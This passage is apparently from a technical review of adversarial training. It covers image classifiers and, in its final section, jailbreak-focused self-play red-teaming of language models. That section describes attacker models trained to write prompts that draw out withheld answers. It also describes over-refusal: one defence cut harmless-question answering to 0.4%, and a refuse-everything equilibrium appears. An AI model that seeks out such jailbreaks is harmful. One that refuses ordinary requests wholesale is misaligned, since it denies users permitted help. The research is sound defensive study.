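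The simplest cure is early stopping, which means keeping the best saved copy of the network. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose that copy, and it scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best copy in hindsight. Penalising large weights, blanking out part of each image and blending pairs of images all did worse, with accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier removed most of the steady decline, but accuracy then swung widely from epoch to epoch. Combined with early stopping, the extra images raised accuracy to 59.8%.

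### What a mismatched loss leaves unexplained

In robust overfitting, a network's robustness keeps rising on its training images and falls only on new ones. If cross-entropy attacks lead the defender to train on harmless perturbations, that could explain a different problem, in which the network fails to become robust on its training images. Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1 compares different perturbations of a single image, so it is not relevant to the gap between training images and new ones.

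The fall also appears under PGD, the cross-entropy attack that the network trained on. If cross-entropy training left a network exposed to attacks on the margin, the fall should be larger under those attacks. In Robey and colleagues' comparison, the PGD-trained network lost 6.46 points under forty-step PGD but only 3.43 under BETA, which maximises the margin.

Under Auto-PGD the same network lost just 1.74 points, but this figure depends on the odd result that Auto-PGD did less damage to the final copy than ordinary PGD did. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a check. The accuracy of its PGD-trained network, which is of a similar size, fell from 52.51% to 46.20% under twenty-step PGD and from 47.51% to 42.31% under the full AutoAttack. The drop under AutoAttack, a strong attack, was 5.20 points, about three times the Auto-PGD figure. Anyone who relied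 on Auto-PGD alone would therefore underestimate both the overfitting and BETA-AT's success in avoiding it.

### The learning rate as the trigger

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the cut in the learning rate. Test robustness held steady until the end of training when they kept the rate constant, but fell whenever they cut it, early or late. The attacker maximised cross-entropy in both cases, so a cross-entropy attack is not sufficient to cause robust overfitting.

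Their explanation depends on "non-robust features", faint patterns that help classify clean images but that an attacker can easily add or remove. Suppose an attacker makes a training image of a cat look like a dog to the network by adding a faint dog-like pattern. At a high learning rate, the defender can't learn to label this image correctly. Once the learning rate drops, smaller steps let it memorise the image as a cat, and the network starts to treat the dog-like pattern as evidence for "cat". A test image of a dog already contains that pattern, so an attacker can now more easily make the network label it "cat".

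The researchers collected adversarial examples that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tried them again after epoch 150. The later network classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not.

The explanation also predicts that if, for example, the network often misclassified attacked cats as dogs in training before the cut, it should more often misclassify attacked dogs as cats in testing afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error across pairs of classes grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. A mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error gives no reason to expect this reversal.

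This account explains BETA-AT's success less well. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained networks against increasingly strong attackers, robust overfitting worsened up to a budget of about 10/255 and then eased. BETA-AT keeps the budget at 8/255 but uses a better search, so one might expect it to overfit slightly more, not less. The comparison is loose, because a larger budget and a better search strengthen an attack in different ways, but the attack objective may still play some part.

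Keeping the learning rate high is a poor remedy. Rice and colleagues found that the sudden cut in the learning rate also produces the peak in robustness, and that every smoother schedule they tried had a lower peak and still overfitted.

### Cures that keep the cross-entropy attack

Wang, Li and colleagues compared several remedies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint, then for the final one.

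| Training method | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.51 / 42.31 | 51.94 / 45.87 |
| TRADES | 48.09 / 46.40 | 52.76 / 45.62 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 / 43.83 | 52.65 / 46.34 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.82 / 49.37 | 53.59 / 53.55 |
| AWP | 50.09 / 49.85 | 53.32 / 53.38 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 / 51.22 | 54.78 / 54.80 |

The most informative case is AWP, which perturbs both the weights and the images to raise the cross-entropy that the defender lowers. The game is still zero-sum, yet the smaller network loses only 0.24 points and the larger one loses nothing. AWP also avoids most of the fall on CIFAR-100, where the final copy is 0.15 points below the best.

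Averaging the weights from successive training steps raises the peak but doesn't prevent the fall. Adding distillation, in which the network also learns from the softer predictions of other trained networks, nearly removes the fall.

ReBAT is Wang, Li and colleagues' own method. It cuts the learning rate by less than usual and penalises differences between the network's predictions and those of a weight-averaged copy. Because of the penalty, the defender and attacker no longer have exactly the same loss, but the attacker still maximises cross-entropy. Even without the penalty, with the ordinary loss for both defender and attacker, halving the learning rate instead of dividing it by ten gave the averaged network a higher peak and only a slight decline.

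In another test, the researchers strengthened the attack after the cut by raising its budget and number of steps, which also reduced overfitting. At a training budget of 12/255, the averaged network's accuracy exceeded 57% under twenty-step PGD at the usual test budget, but a training budget of 16/255 lowered robustness.

A separate attack objective is therefore not necessary to prevent robust overfitting. BETA-AT may still prevent it in a different way, so these results refute the claim that robust overfitting is caused by the lack of a separate objective more clearly than the claim that BETA-AT prevents it.

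### MART and TRADES as test cases

MART already gives its players different losses. In Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, the attacker maximises ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$. The defender minimises

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x+\delta)\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

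The second term penalises high confidence in a wrong class. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, and gives it more weight when the network has low confidence on the clean image.

TRADES is a zero-sum game, even though its defender and attacker optimise different expressions. The defender minimises the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a multiple of the divergence, and the attacker maximises the divergence. The attacker can't affect the loss on the clean image, so a perturbation that maximises the divergence also maximises the defender's whole loss.

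In Robey and colleagues' comparison, MART lost 6.86 points under forty-step PGD, slightly more than plain PGD training, while zero-sum TRADES lost 4.84. Separating the attacker's and defender's losses was therefore not enough. Robey and colleagues could answer that MART separates them in the wrong way, because its attacker keeps cross-entropy. That would be a fair reply, but it would change the claim to one about which loss the attacker uses, rather than whether the defender shares it.

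MART doesn't always decline so much. With a WideResNet-34-10 in its original paper, its accuracy fell only from 58.56% to 57.39% under twenty-step PGD, and by 0.05 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack on the margin. The learning rate was first cut at epoch 75 and the training settings were different, so the size of the fall depends on the whole training recipe.

The experiments behind MART suggest that the defender's loss affects robustness more than the attacker's does, at least on some images. Wang, Zou and colleagues took the 13% of training images that a trained network misclassified even without an attack. Replacing ten-step PGD with a one-step attack on those images hardly changed the final robustness, but adding the divergence term to the defender's loss raised robustness significantly. Giving MART's attacker the divergence as its objective brought no benefit, and they did not try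 the margin.

MART's advantage also shrinks under stronger tests. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used early stopping for every method and measured robust accuracy of 50.80% for PGD training, 51.91% for TRADES and 51.93% for MART. The PGD figure is an average over ten networks, while the TRADES and MART figures each come from the better of two, which slightly favours those methods. With extra images, MART did no better than PGD training. One large MART network scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under the paper's stronger attacks, which suggests that the network's gradients made the weaker attack less effective.

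### Changing only the attacker's loss

A cleaner test would keep PGD training the same and replace only the attacker's cross-entropy with the margin. Gowal and colleagues tried margin attacks inside adversarial training and reported gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead an attacker without the network being robust. Using cross-entropy for the attack reduced the masking. This is evidence that a margin attack doesn't automatically improve training. However, they always kept the best saved copy of the network, so the experiment can't show whether a margin attack prevents the late decline.

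Gradient masking is also a possible concern for BETA-AT. Its best twenty-step network scored 3.93 points lower under Auto-PGD than under forty-step PGD. This doesn't prove masking, since TRADES and MART networks show similar gaps. AutoAttack's gradient-free component would be a useful check, but Robey and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for any BETA-AT network.

The appendix of *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots the loss surfaces around a few test images for networks trained with margin and cross-entropy attacks. Training with the margin gave somewhat flatter surfaces, and the improvement was larger with one-step attacks than with multi-step ones. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the margin helps mainly by making a short search more effective. Robey and colleagues' theoretical argument, by contrast, is about exact searches,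 where the choice of loss should matter even if the attacker has unlimited steps.

The attacker and defender can share a better loss. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) proposes a loss that compares the right class with each wrong class and averages the results. In one method, GAIR, it replaces cross-entropy for both attacker and defender. The paper reports significant improvements from using the loss in existing methods, but its tests used twenty-step PGD, which overestimated the large MART network's robustness by more than ten points.

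The way an experiment defines the margin also matters. *MMA Training* (2018) points out that a smooth version of the margin gives the same PGD perturbation as cross-entropy, because the two gradients point in the same direction and PGD ignores their length. Testing Robey and colleagues' idea therefore requires an attack on the largest margin, or on one wrong class at a time.

### Repeated experiments and equal computation

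The evidence for BETA-AT comes from the team that proposed it. Fast-BAT was tested again in the LeGo-BiO experiments at a budget of 10/255, where it beat gradient alignment by 3.40 points under PGD. This supports the original finding, but the test was not independent because Prashant Khanduri is an author of both papers.

BETA-AT's extra computation is a serious confounder. The version that uses the least computation takes five steps for each wrong class and needs 46 gradient computations per image, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD training. Even so, its best checkpoint was less robust than the PGD network's under all five attacks in the comparison, though more accurate on clean images. Its final checkpoint was more robust than the PGD network's under forty-step PGD and BETA, but not under Auto-PGD.

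Robey and colleagues plot accuracy against training time for five, ten and twenty steps of each method, but they don't include PGD training that matches the amount of search in ten-step BETA-AT, for example by taking ten steps from each of nine random starts. Running PGD for more steps probably wouldn't raise the peak, because Gowal and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten steps, but it might still affect the decline.

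The leading entries on RobustBench use other methods. The two highest best-known scores are 73.71%, for the very large network trained with synthetic images, and 73.10%, for the network with a component added after training. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined larger networks, a smoother activation function and weight averaging, raising the record under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 65.88% with extra data and from 53.74% to 57.20% without it. None of these methods requires the attacker to have its own objective, and the gains are much larger than BETA-AT's advantage over the best saved copy from PGD training.

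### An experiment that would separate the causes

A two-class problem is a quick first test, because BETA-AT with PGD steps would then be identical to ordinary PGD training. If a network that distinguishes only cats from dogs still overfits, the mismatch between the two losses can't be the cause in that case.

An experiment with ten classes needs to vary the attack objective and the amount of search independently. The table shows four ways to train with a ten-step attack.

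| Attack objective | Searches per image | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | One random start | 11 |
| Cross-entropy | Nine random starts, keeping the highest loss | 91 |
| Largest margin | One random start | 11 |
| Margin of each wrong class | One for each class, keeping the largest | 91 |

The extra search explains the gains if the final network stays close to its best copy whenever the attacker makes nine searches, and the objective explains them if this happens whenever the attacker uses the margin. Nine searches from random starts may explore less widely than nine aimed at different classes, so a fifth version should run BETA's searches but keep the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy. It would differ from BETA-AT only in how it chooses among the perturbations it finds.

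Fast-BAT's published tests leave the effect of the implicit gradient uncertain. To measure it, the experimenters would train every version with and without the second term of the defender's gradient. The attack would have to step along the gradient itself rather than its sign, because the sign has no useful derivative. Dividing each gradient by its length would keep the steps comparable across objectives. In at least one set of runs, the second term would need the full weight that the chain rule gives it.

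All versions should use the same network, data and learning-rate schedule. Each should be trained several times, with AutoAttack results reported for both the best and the final checkpoint. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100 would be especially informative, because cross-entropy can mislead an attacker more there. If the gains come from the attack objective, replacing cross-entropy with the margin should make a bigger difference than on CIFAR-10.

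## Whether robustness carries over to other attack types

The evidence for bi-level training of deep networks comes from attacks that limit how much each pixel value may change. A model in use may face an attacker who uses another search algorithm or loss, aims for one particular wrong class, has a larger budget, or makes a different kind of change, such as rotating the image. The table shows which of these variations the published tests of three bi-level methods covered.

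| Change from the training attack | BETA-AT | Fast-BAT | LeGo-BiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another algorithm or loss | Yes, including Auto-PGD | Yes, including AutoAttack | No, PGD throughout |
| One chosen wrong class as the goal | No | No | No |
| Larger budget | No | Yes, twice as large | No |
| Different perturbation set | No | No | No |

The linear spam filters were tested more broadly, on emails from later years, when the senders' aims, methods and limits could all have changed. But nobody controlled those changes, so we can't tell from the results which of them a filter withstood.

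### Another search or another aim

In theory, exact min-max training accounts for any attack within the perturbation set, whatever its search algorithm or objective. Real training only approximates this, so robustness to a new attack algorithm or loss needs to be tested separately.

Testing against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class is less important. An attacker who wants a panda labelled "gibbon" succeeds only if the model gets the panda wrong, so this attacker can't succeed more often than one who accepts any error. Fast-BAT's network has 45.19% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. If AutoAttack found every adversarial example, an attacker who wanted one particular wrong class could succeed on at most 54.81% of images, and probably on far fewer.

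### Twice the budget

Zhang and colleagues trained networks at one budget and tested them at another. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Trained at 8/255, tested at 8/255 | Trained at 8/255, tested at 16/255 | Trained at 16/255, tested at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255, tested at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 41.87% | 7.91% | 31.66% | 12.49% |
| Two-step PGD | 41.73% | 7.54% | 41.59% | 15.40% |
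| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 43.24% | 9.48% | 38.69% | 17.97% |
| Fast-BAT | 45.19% | 11.51% | 43.64% | 18.79% |

Fast-BAT kept its lead when the attacker's budget doubled to 16/255, but none of the networks had much robustness left. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% accuracy, and no attack can lower it. Fast-BAT's network did only slightly better than that, and the other three did worse.

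Robustness carries over much better from a large budget to a small one than the reverse, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller. Training Fast-BAT at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raised its robust accuracy at the larger budget by 7.28 points and lowered it at the smaller one by only 1.55. Standard accuracy fell the most, from 79.97% to 68.16%. Fast-AT lost about ten points at the smaller budget, probably because its training is unstable at 16/255.

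### A different perturbation set

Every attack in the Fast-BAT experiments, including those in the appendices, limits the change to each pixel value. A common alternative limits the perturbation's Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 divides the full change equally among ten of them, each value moves by 0.5/√10, or about 0.158. That is about five times the per-value limit of 8/255. To stay within the per-value limit, the attacker would have to spread the change over about 254 values. The per-value limit also allows attacks that the Euclidean limit forbids, because moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of 1.74.

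An attack can be limited by how much it changes each pixel value or by the Euclidean size of its whole change. Neither limit generally allows every attack the other does, so a guarantee for one doesn't fully cover the other. A guarantee at 8/255 per pixel value covers all Euclidean attacks only up to a size of 8/255, or about 0.031, because a larger attack could concentrate its whole change in a single value and exceed the per-value limit.

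Changing the attack objective can't close this gap, because the objective only affects which perturbation the attacker chooses from the set C. Suppose two models give identical outputs for every perturbation in C around every training image, but only one of them recognises rotated images. Any attack objective that depends on those outputs ranks the perturbations in C identically for both models, and the defender's loss is also the same, so the training problem doesn't favour the model that recognises rotated images.

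A network may still become robust to attacks outside the set as a side effect of training. In *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared networks under three limits: 0.03 for each pixel value, a Euclidean size of 0.5, and a total change of 12, which is enough to switch twelve pixel values from one extreme to the other. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, measured under AutoAttack in every column of figures except the first. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks on it.

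| Training attacks | No attack | Pixel limit | Euclidean limit | Total limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit only | 83.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| Euclidean limit only | 90.2% | 22.7% | 63.1% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| All three, worst for each image | 81.0% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| All three, averaged | 84.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| All three, combined at each step | 81.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
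| All three, learned weights | 81.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% |

The network trained only with the pixel limit did better under the Euclidean attack than under the pixel-limited attack, and it came within six points of the network trained for Euclidean attacks. Robustness therefore transferred well at this budget, even without a guarantee. Under the total limit, however, the network's accuracy fell to 13.7%, so a defender who had tested only the Euclidean attack would have been far too confident in it.

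### Training on several attack types

The simplest way to cover more attack types is to include them in training. With three types, the defender can train on the worst of the three perturbations for each image or on the average loss over all of them. MSD, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead builds a single perturbation iteratively. At each iteration, it computes a step suited to each type of limit and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

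Wang and colleagues gave each type a weight that changes during training. With K types, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the perturbation set of type i, their problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{w,\;\delta_i \in \mathcal{C}_i}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell(\theta, x+\delta_i, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The last term penalises unequal weights. If γ is zero, all the weight goes to the type with the highest loss. If γ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the defender trains on the average.

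For intermediate values of γ, as long as no weight reaches zero, the best weight for each attack type is 1/K plus the amount by which its loss exceeds the average, divided by γ. If the losses are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 and γ is 1, the weights are about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The defender therefore concentrates on the most damaging type without ignoring the others. The algorithm approximates these weights by alternating a training step for the model with several gradient steps for the weights and perturbations.

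Compared with training on the pixel limit alone, learned weights raised accuracy under the total limit from 13.7% to 52.3%. They lowered accuracy under the pixel limit by 0.9 points and standard accuracy by 1.8 points, a good trade-off for a defender who expects all three attack types. Training took about 15% longer than averaging over the attack types or using the worst one.

The advantage over MSD is less certain. Against all three attacks, it was 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, reported without error bars, and 3.4 points on MNIST (59.3% versus 55.9%). AutoAttack also wasn't always the strongest test. On CIFAR-10, a separate group of attacks under the total limit left the network with learned weights at 50.0% and the one trained on averages at 54.0%, both lower than the AutoAttack figures in the table.

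Training on the worst attack type for each image is the same problem with γ set to zero, yet it scored 15.4 points lower than learned weights against all three attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable training, caused by putting all the weight on one type. As with single-type training, the defender's method of solving the problem can matter as much as its formulation.

All of these methods are zero-sum, because the weights and the perturbations both raise the defender's own loss and the penalty on unequal weights doesn't depend on the model. The large gain came from adding perturbation sets, without giving the attacker a separate objective. The comparison includes only attack types used in training, so it shows the gain only for those types.

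### Preparing for types that nobody listed

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, replaces the list with one broad set. It measures the distance between two images by comparing their features inside a neural network, and allows the attacker any change that keeps this distance small. A slight rotation can change many pixel values near edges by far more than 8/255 while barely changing the features, so this set may contain it.

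Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, against five kinds of attack not used in training. They reported that when a network had to withstand all five, their model was more than twice as accurate as the next best. The method is still min-max training with a known perturbation set, and its protection depends on how well the feature distance matches the changes that real attackers make.

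Variation regularisation, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022, keeps the usual set and adds a penalty to the defender's loss:

$$\lambda \max_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2 \in \mathcal{C}} \big\|h(x+\delta_1) - h(x+\delta_2)\big\|.$$

Here h(x) stands for the network's features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker looks for the two allowed perturbations whose features differ most, and the defender tries to bring those features closer together. If the features vary little across the perturbations allowed in training, they may also vary little for perturbations somewhat outside that set. Dai and colleagues found that the penalty improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that combining it with perceptual training worked better still.

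This is the best reason to think a new objective could help outside the perturbation set. It is consistent with the argument about the two models, because the benefit depends on an assumption about how features behave beyond C. But it isn't evidence for separating the two players' objectives, because the defender lowers the same feature difference that the attacker raises.

### Benchmarks for unforeseen attacks

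In 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced a benchmark for attacks that a model wasn't trained against, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its attacks include fog, snow, JPEG distortions and striped patterns called Gabor noise. The attacker adjusts the fog's pattern to make the model fail, whereas an ordinary test of image quality would use random fog.

Accuracy is hard to compare across attack types because there is no natural way to match a pixel limit of 8/255 to a density of fog. The 2019 benchmark therefore scores each model relative to one trained on the attack in question, over several attack strengths. If a model averages 30% accuracy under fog and a model trained on fog averages 60%, the first model scores 50 out of 100.

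A 2023 revision, called ImageNet-UA, added eighteen attacks that don't use the usual mathematical limits on pixel changes. It found that existing measures of robustness failed to capture robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that other training strategies beat standard robust training. MultiRobustBench, also from 2023, tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but under the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing. The test is severe because some of those attacks are very strong, but it shows that average robustness is a poor guide to the worst case.

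None of the published experiments for BETA-AT, Fast-BAT or LeGo-BiO uses these benchmarks. Running the existing attacks on saved copies of the networks would show whether the training methods' gains extend to attacks other than those that limit pixel changes, and would be much easier than designing a new training method.

### Learning new attacks one after another

A defender who discovers a new attack could train the existing model on it, but the model may then lose its robustness to earlier attacks. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) addresses this problem with a system called DDeR. The system starts with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on images and text, and freezes CLIP's parameters.

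DDeR adds a group of small trainable modules ("experts") and a separate "router" for each new attack. A router is a single network layer that selects and weights the experts. The defender doesn't know which attack produced an image, so another small network selects the router. To avoid storing old images, the system keeps the mean and covariance of their features and samples artificial features from these statistics when it learns a new attack.

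The researchers trained DDeR on five attacks in turn, then tested it on five unseen types. The elastic attack bends the image locally. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for DDeR, ordinary PGD training, an earlier continual method called SSEAT, and AFD, which is meant to separate robust features from fragile ones.

| Method | No attack | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
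| PGD training | 60.12% | 40.24% | 21.37% | 41.87% | 48.14% | 48.56% |
| SSEAT | 61.01% | 44.13% | 35.79% | 49.17% | 51.32% | 58.72% |
| AFD | 66.18% | 45.36% | 39.25% | 48.67% | 50.66% | 55.48% |
| DDeR | 70.34% | 47.49% | 48.31% | 53.49% | 60.45% | 59.36% |

DDeR did best in every column, but it also started from a higher standard accuracy, which the frozen CLIP model may partly explain. Its lead over PGD training was 10.22 points on clean images, and its leads under fog, Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks were all within three points of that. Its lead was much larger only under snow, at 26.94 points. The comparison includes no undefended network, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped against fog.

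A more serious problem with the tests on familiar attacks is that the accuracies look too high. DDeR scored 67.38% under PGD and 68.49% under AutoAttack, both less than three points below its standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the leading model in Bunzel's comparison by about 18 points. In a test of DDeR's components, the basic network scored 58.13% under an attack called DeepFool and 49.33% on clean images. DeepFool normally keeps changing an image until the model's answer changes, so it shouldn't improve a network's accuracy.

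The most likely explanation is that the researchers generated the attacked images in advance, using a different network. In the Fast-BAT experiments, PGD attacks aimed at the Fast-BAT network left it with 48.67% accuracy, but attacks generated on three undefended networks left it with between 78.03% and 79.93%, almost its full standard accuracy. If DDeR's tests also used attacks generated on other networks, they measure how well it recognises familiar kinds of altered image, but not how well it resists an attacker who can adapt to it. Such an attacker could also try to make DDeR choose the wrong router.

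DDeR's results against several attack types combined are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on attacks with pixel, Euclidean and total limits, and report accuracies of 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21%. They also report 38.21% as the accuracy against all three combined. For all seven methods compared, the combined figure equals the lowest single figure. This would require every image classified correctly under the most damaging attack to be classified correctly under the other two as well. It seems more likely that they took the lowest figure instead of checking each image against all three attacks. If so, the true combined accuracy could be lower.

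### Holding out an attack at the upper level

A bi-level method could prepare a model for unseen attack types by training it on some types at the lower level and evaluating it on another at the upper level. No published method seems to do this with whole perturbation sets. The closest is MID, which holds out one attack from a small pool in each training round (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*).

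1. Compute the training loss on all the attacks in the pool except one.
2. Take a trial gradient step that lowers this loss, and keep the result as a temporary model.
3. Compute the temporary model's loss on the attack left out.
4. Update the original model to lower the sum of the two losses.

Write A for the attacks in the first step, B for the one left out, J for the loss and α for the size of the trial step. The defender minimises

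$$J_A(\theta) + J_B\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla J_A(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; J_A(\theta) + J_B(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla J_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla J_B(\theta).$$

The last term rewards parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions. If the gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 0), their dot product is 2, and a trial step with α = 0.1 lowers the loss on the unseen attack by about 0.2. If they are (1, 2) and (2, −2), the dot product is −2, and the same step raises that loss by about 0.2. MID therefore favours changes that help against both attacks.

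In MID, the lower level is a trial step by the defender, whereas in BETA-AT and Fast-BAT it is the attacker's search. Besides classification loss, the loss J includes terms that encourage the network's features for an attacked image to match those that a fixed "teacher" network computes for the clean image. These features should also let a decoder rebuild an image that gives similar teacher features.

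MID's pool contains clean images and images attacked with PGD or MIM, which is PGD with momentum. Each attack has an untargeted version, which is optimised to cause any error, and a targeted version, which is optimised to produce a chosen class. All of them limit the change to each pixel value, so the attacks MID holds out can differ from the others in search procedure or objective, but never in the set of allowed perturbations. Several of the "unknown" attacks in its tests are also closely related to PGD, including the one-step fast gradient sign method.

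On CIFAR-10, MID scored 53.29% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.88% for ordinary adversarial training. Under JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels and so tests a different perturbation set, MID scored 65.70% and ordinary adversarial training 56.92%. Another defence, ARN, scored higher than both, at 68.57%. On MNIST, ARN led MID by much more under JSMA, with 83.25% to 58.76%. Zhang and colleagues also report good results against six further attacks, including stAdv, which moves pixels around instead of changing their values separately.

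These figures have the same problem as DDeR's. MID's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 64.48%, but its accuracy under untargeted PGD is 69.88%, so leaving every image unchanged would cause more errors than the attack. MID's accuracy was 68.08% under untargeted MIM and 45.12% under targeted MIM, although an exact search for any wrong class would do at least as much damage as an exact search for a chosen one. The paper describes its attacks in one place as aimed directly at the tested model, and in another as fixed images made with the teacher. The second description would explain the results better.

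A stronger version would hold out whole perturbation sets. Let φ stand for training choices such as the budgets or the strength of variation regularisation. Let $\theta_{-i}(\phi)$ be the parameters that result from training with those choices on every attack type except i, and $L_i$ the worst-case loss for type i. The upper level would then solve

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i L_i\big(\theta_{-i}(\phi)\big).$$

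This works like cross-validation, with attack types in place of portions of the data. A setting that helps against pixel attacks but leaves the model exposed to fog, rotation and recolouring would do badly, because each of these types is held out in turn.

The method would take a lot of computation. With five attack types, judging one choice of φ takes five training runs, and each run attacks every image in four ways. If one run with a single type takes two hours, as seven-step PGD training did in the Fast-BAT experiments, judging each choice would take about 40 hours. MID's trial step avoids these training runs, but it measures only the immediate effect of a small update.

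It also would not guarantee robustness to a sixth type. Two models can behave identically on all five types and differently on the sixth, just as they can agree on every allowed pixel change but differ on rotations. The five types would give useful evidence only if they were very different from one another. The final test would need attack types that neither level of the optimisation had used, and the attacks would have to target the finished model.

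## Language models: one reward or two

Developers of language models also use adversarial training, mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out answers the model was trained to withhold. Two recent methods train an attacker and a defender together. Self-RedTeam starts from a zero-sum game with one shared reward, and AdvGame gives each player its own reward.

### When the attack is a prompt

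An image attack limited to 8/255 per pixel leaves the picture looking the same, so the correct label doesn't change. Text has no comparable limit, because changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, while rewriting every word can leave the request as it was. Researchers therefore restrict meaning. The attacker starts with a "seed" request and must keep its intent, and another language model judges whether it has. The perturbation set is whatever this judge accepts, so the judge's mistakes change the set.

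Text is also discrete, so PGD can't change a word by a small amount the way it can raise a pixel value by 2/255. Both methods instead have a language model write whole prompts and train it to make successful ones more likely.

The defender's task changes too, because a language model can refuse to answer, whereas a classifier always has to pick a class. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences, including one that comes close to doing this. That defence, LLM-LAT, trains a model against perturbations of its internal activations. On Llama3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 25.9% to 2.3%, but the share of harmless questions the model answered in XSTest, a test for needless refusals, fell from 92.4%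 to 0.4%.

### The zero-sum game and its theorem

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both roles. As attacker it writes a prompt a, as defender it writes a response d, and a reward model scores the pair from −1 to 1. With $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ for the two players' policies, meaning their rules for generating text, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\, \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big].$$

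An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. A bare refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful.

The paper's theorem is about a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. At an equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction.

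1. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe response. An attacker who always sent it would bring the reward down to −1.
2. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium reward is also −1.
3. A defender who refused everything would score at least 0 against that attacker. The defender could therefore improve by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

Like the worst-case bound for images, the theorem covers attackers with any goal but requires an exact solution, which training may never reach. Also, "safe" means only that the reward model gives a score of at least 0.

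The proof assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their responses at random. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gave a perfect answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half would satisfy this bound.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a helpful model. Suppose that for some prompt, no response scores better than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium even though the defender is useless.

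### The reward used in training

The reward in the experiments is more complicated. WildGuard, a classifier, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmlessness of its response, and another for refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. The attacker receives the negative of both. If each amount is 1, the defender's scores are:

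| Response | Prompt labelled harmful | Prompt labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

The theorem assumes that a refusal always scores 0, which is no longer true. The proof still works for prompts labelled harmful, because a harmful answer to them scores less than any refusal. For prompts labelled benign, it works only if harmlessness is worth more than correct refusal. If the two are worth the same, a harmful answer to these prompts scores the same as a refusal. This matters because a good jailbreak may well look benign to the classifier.

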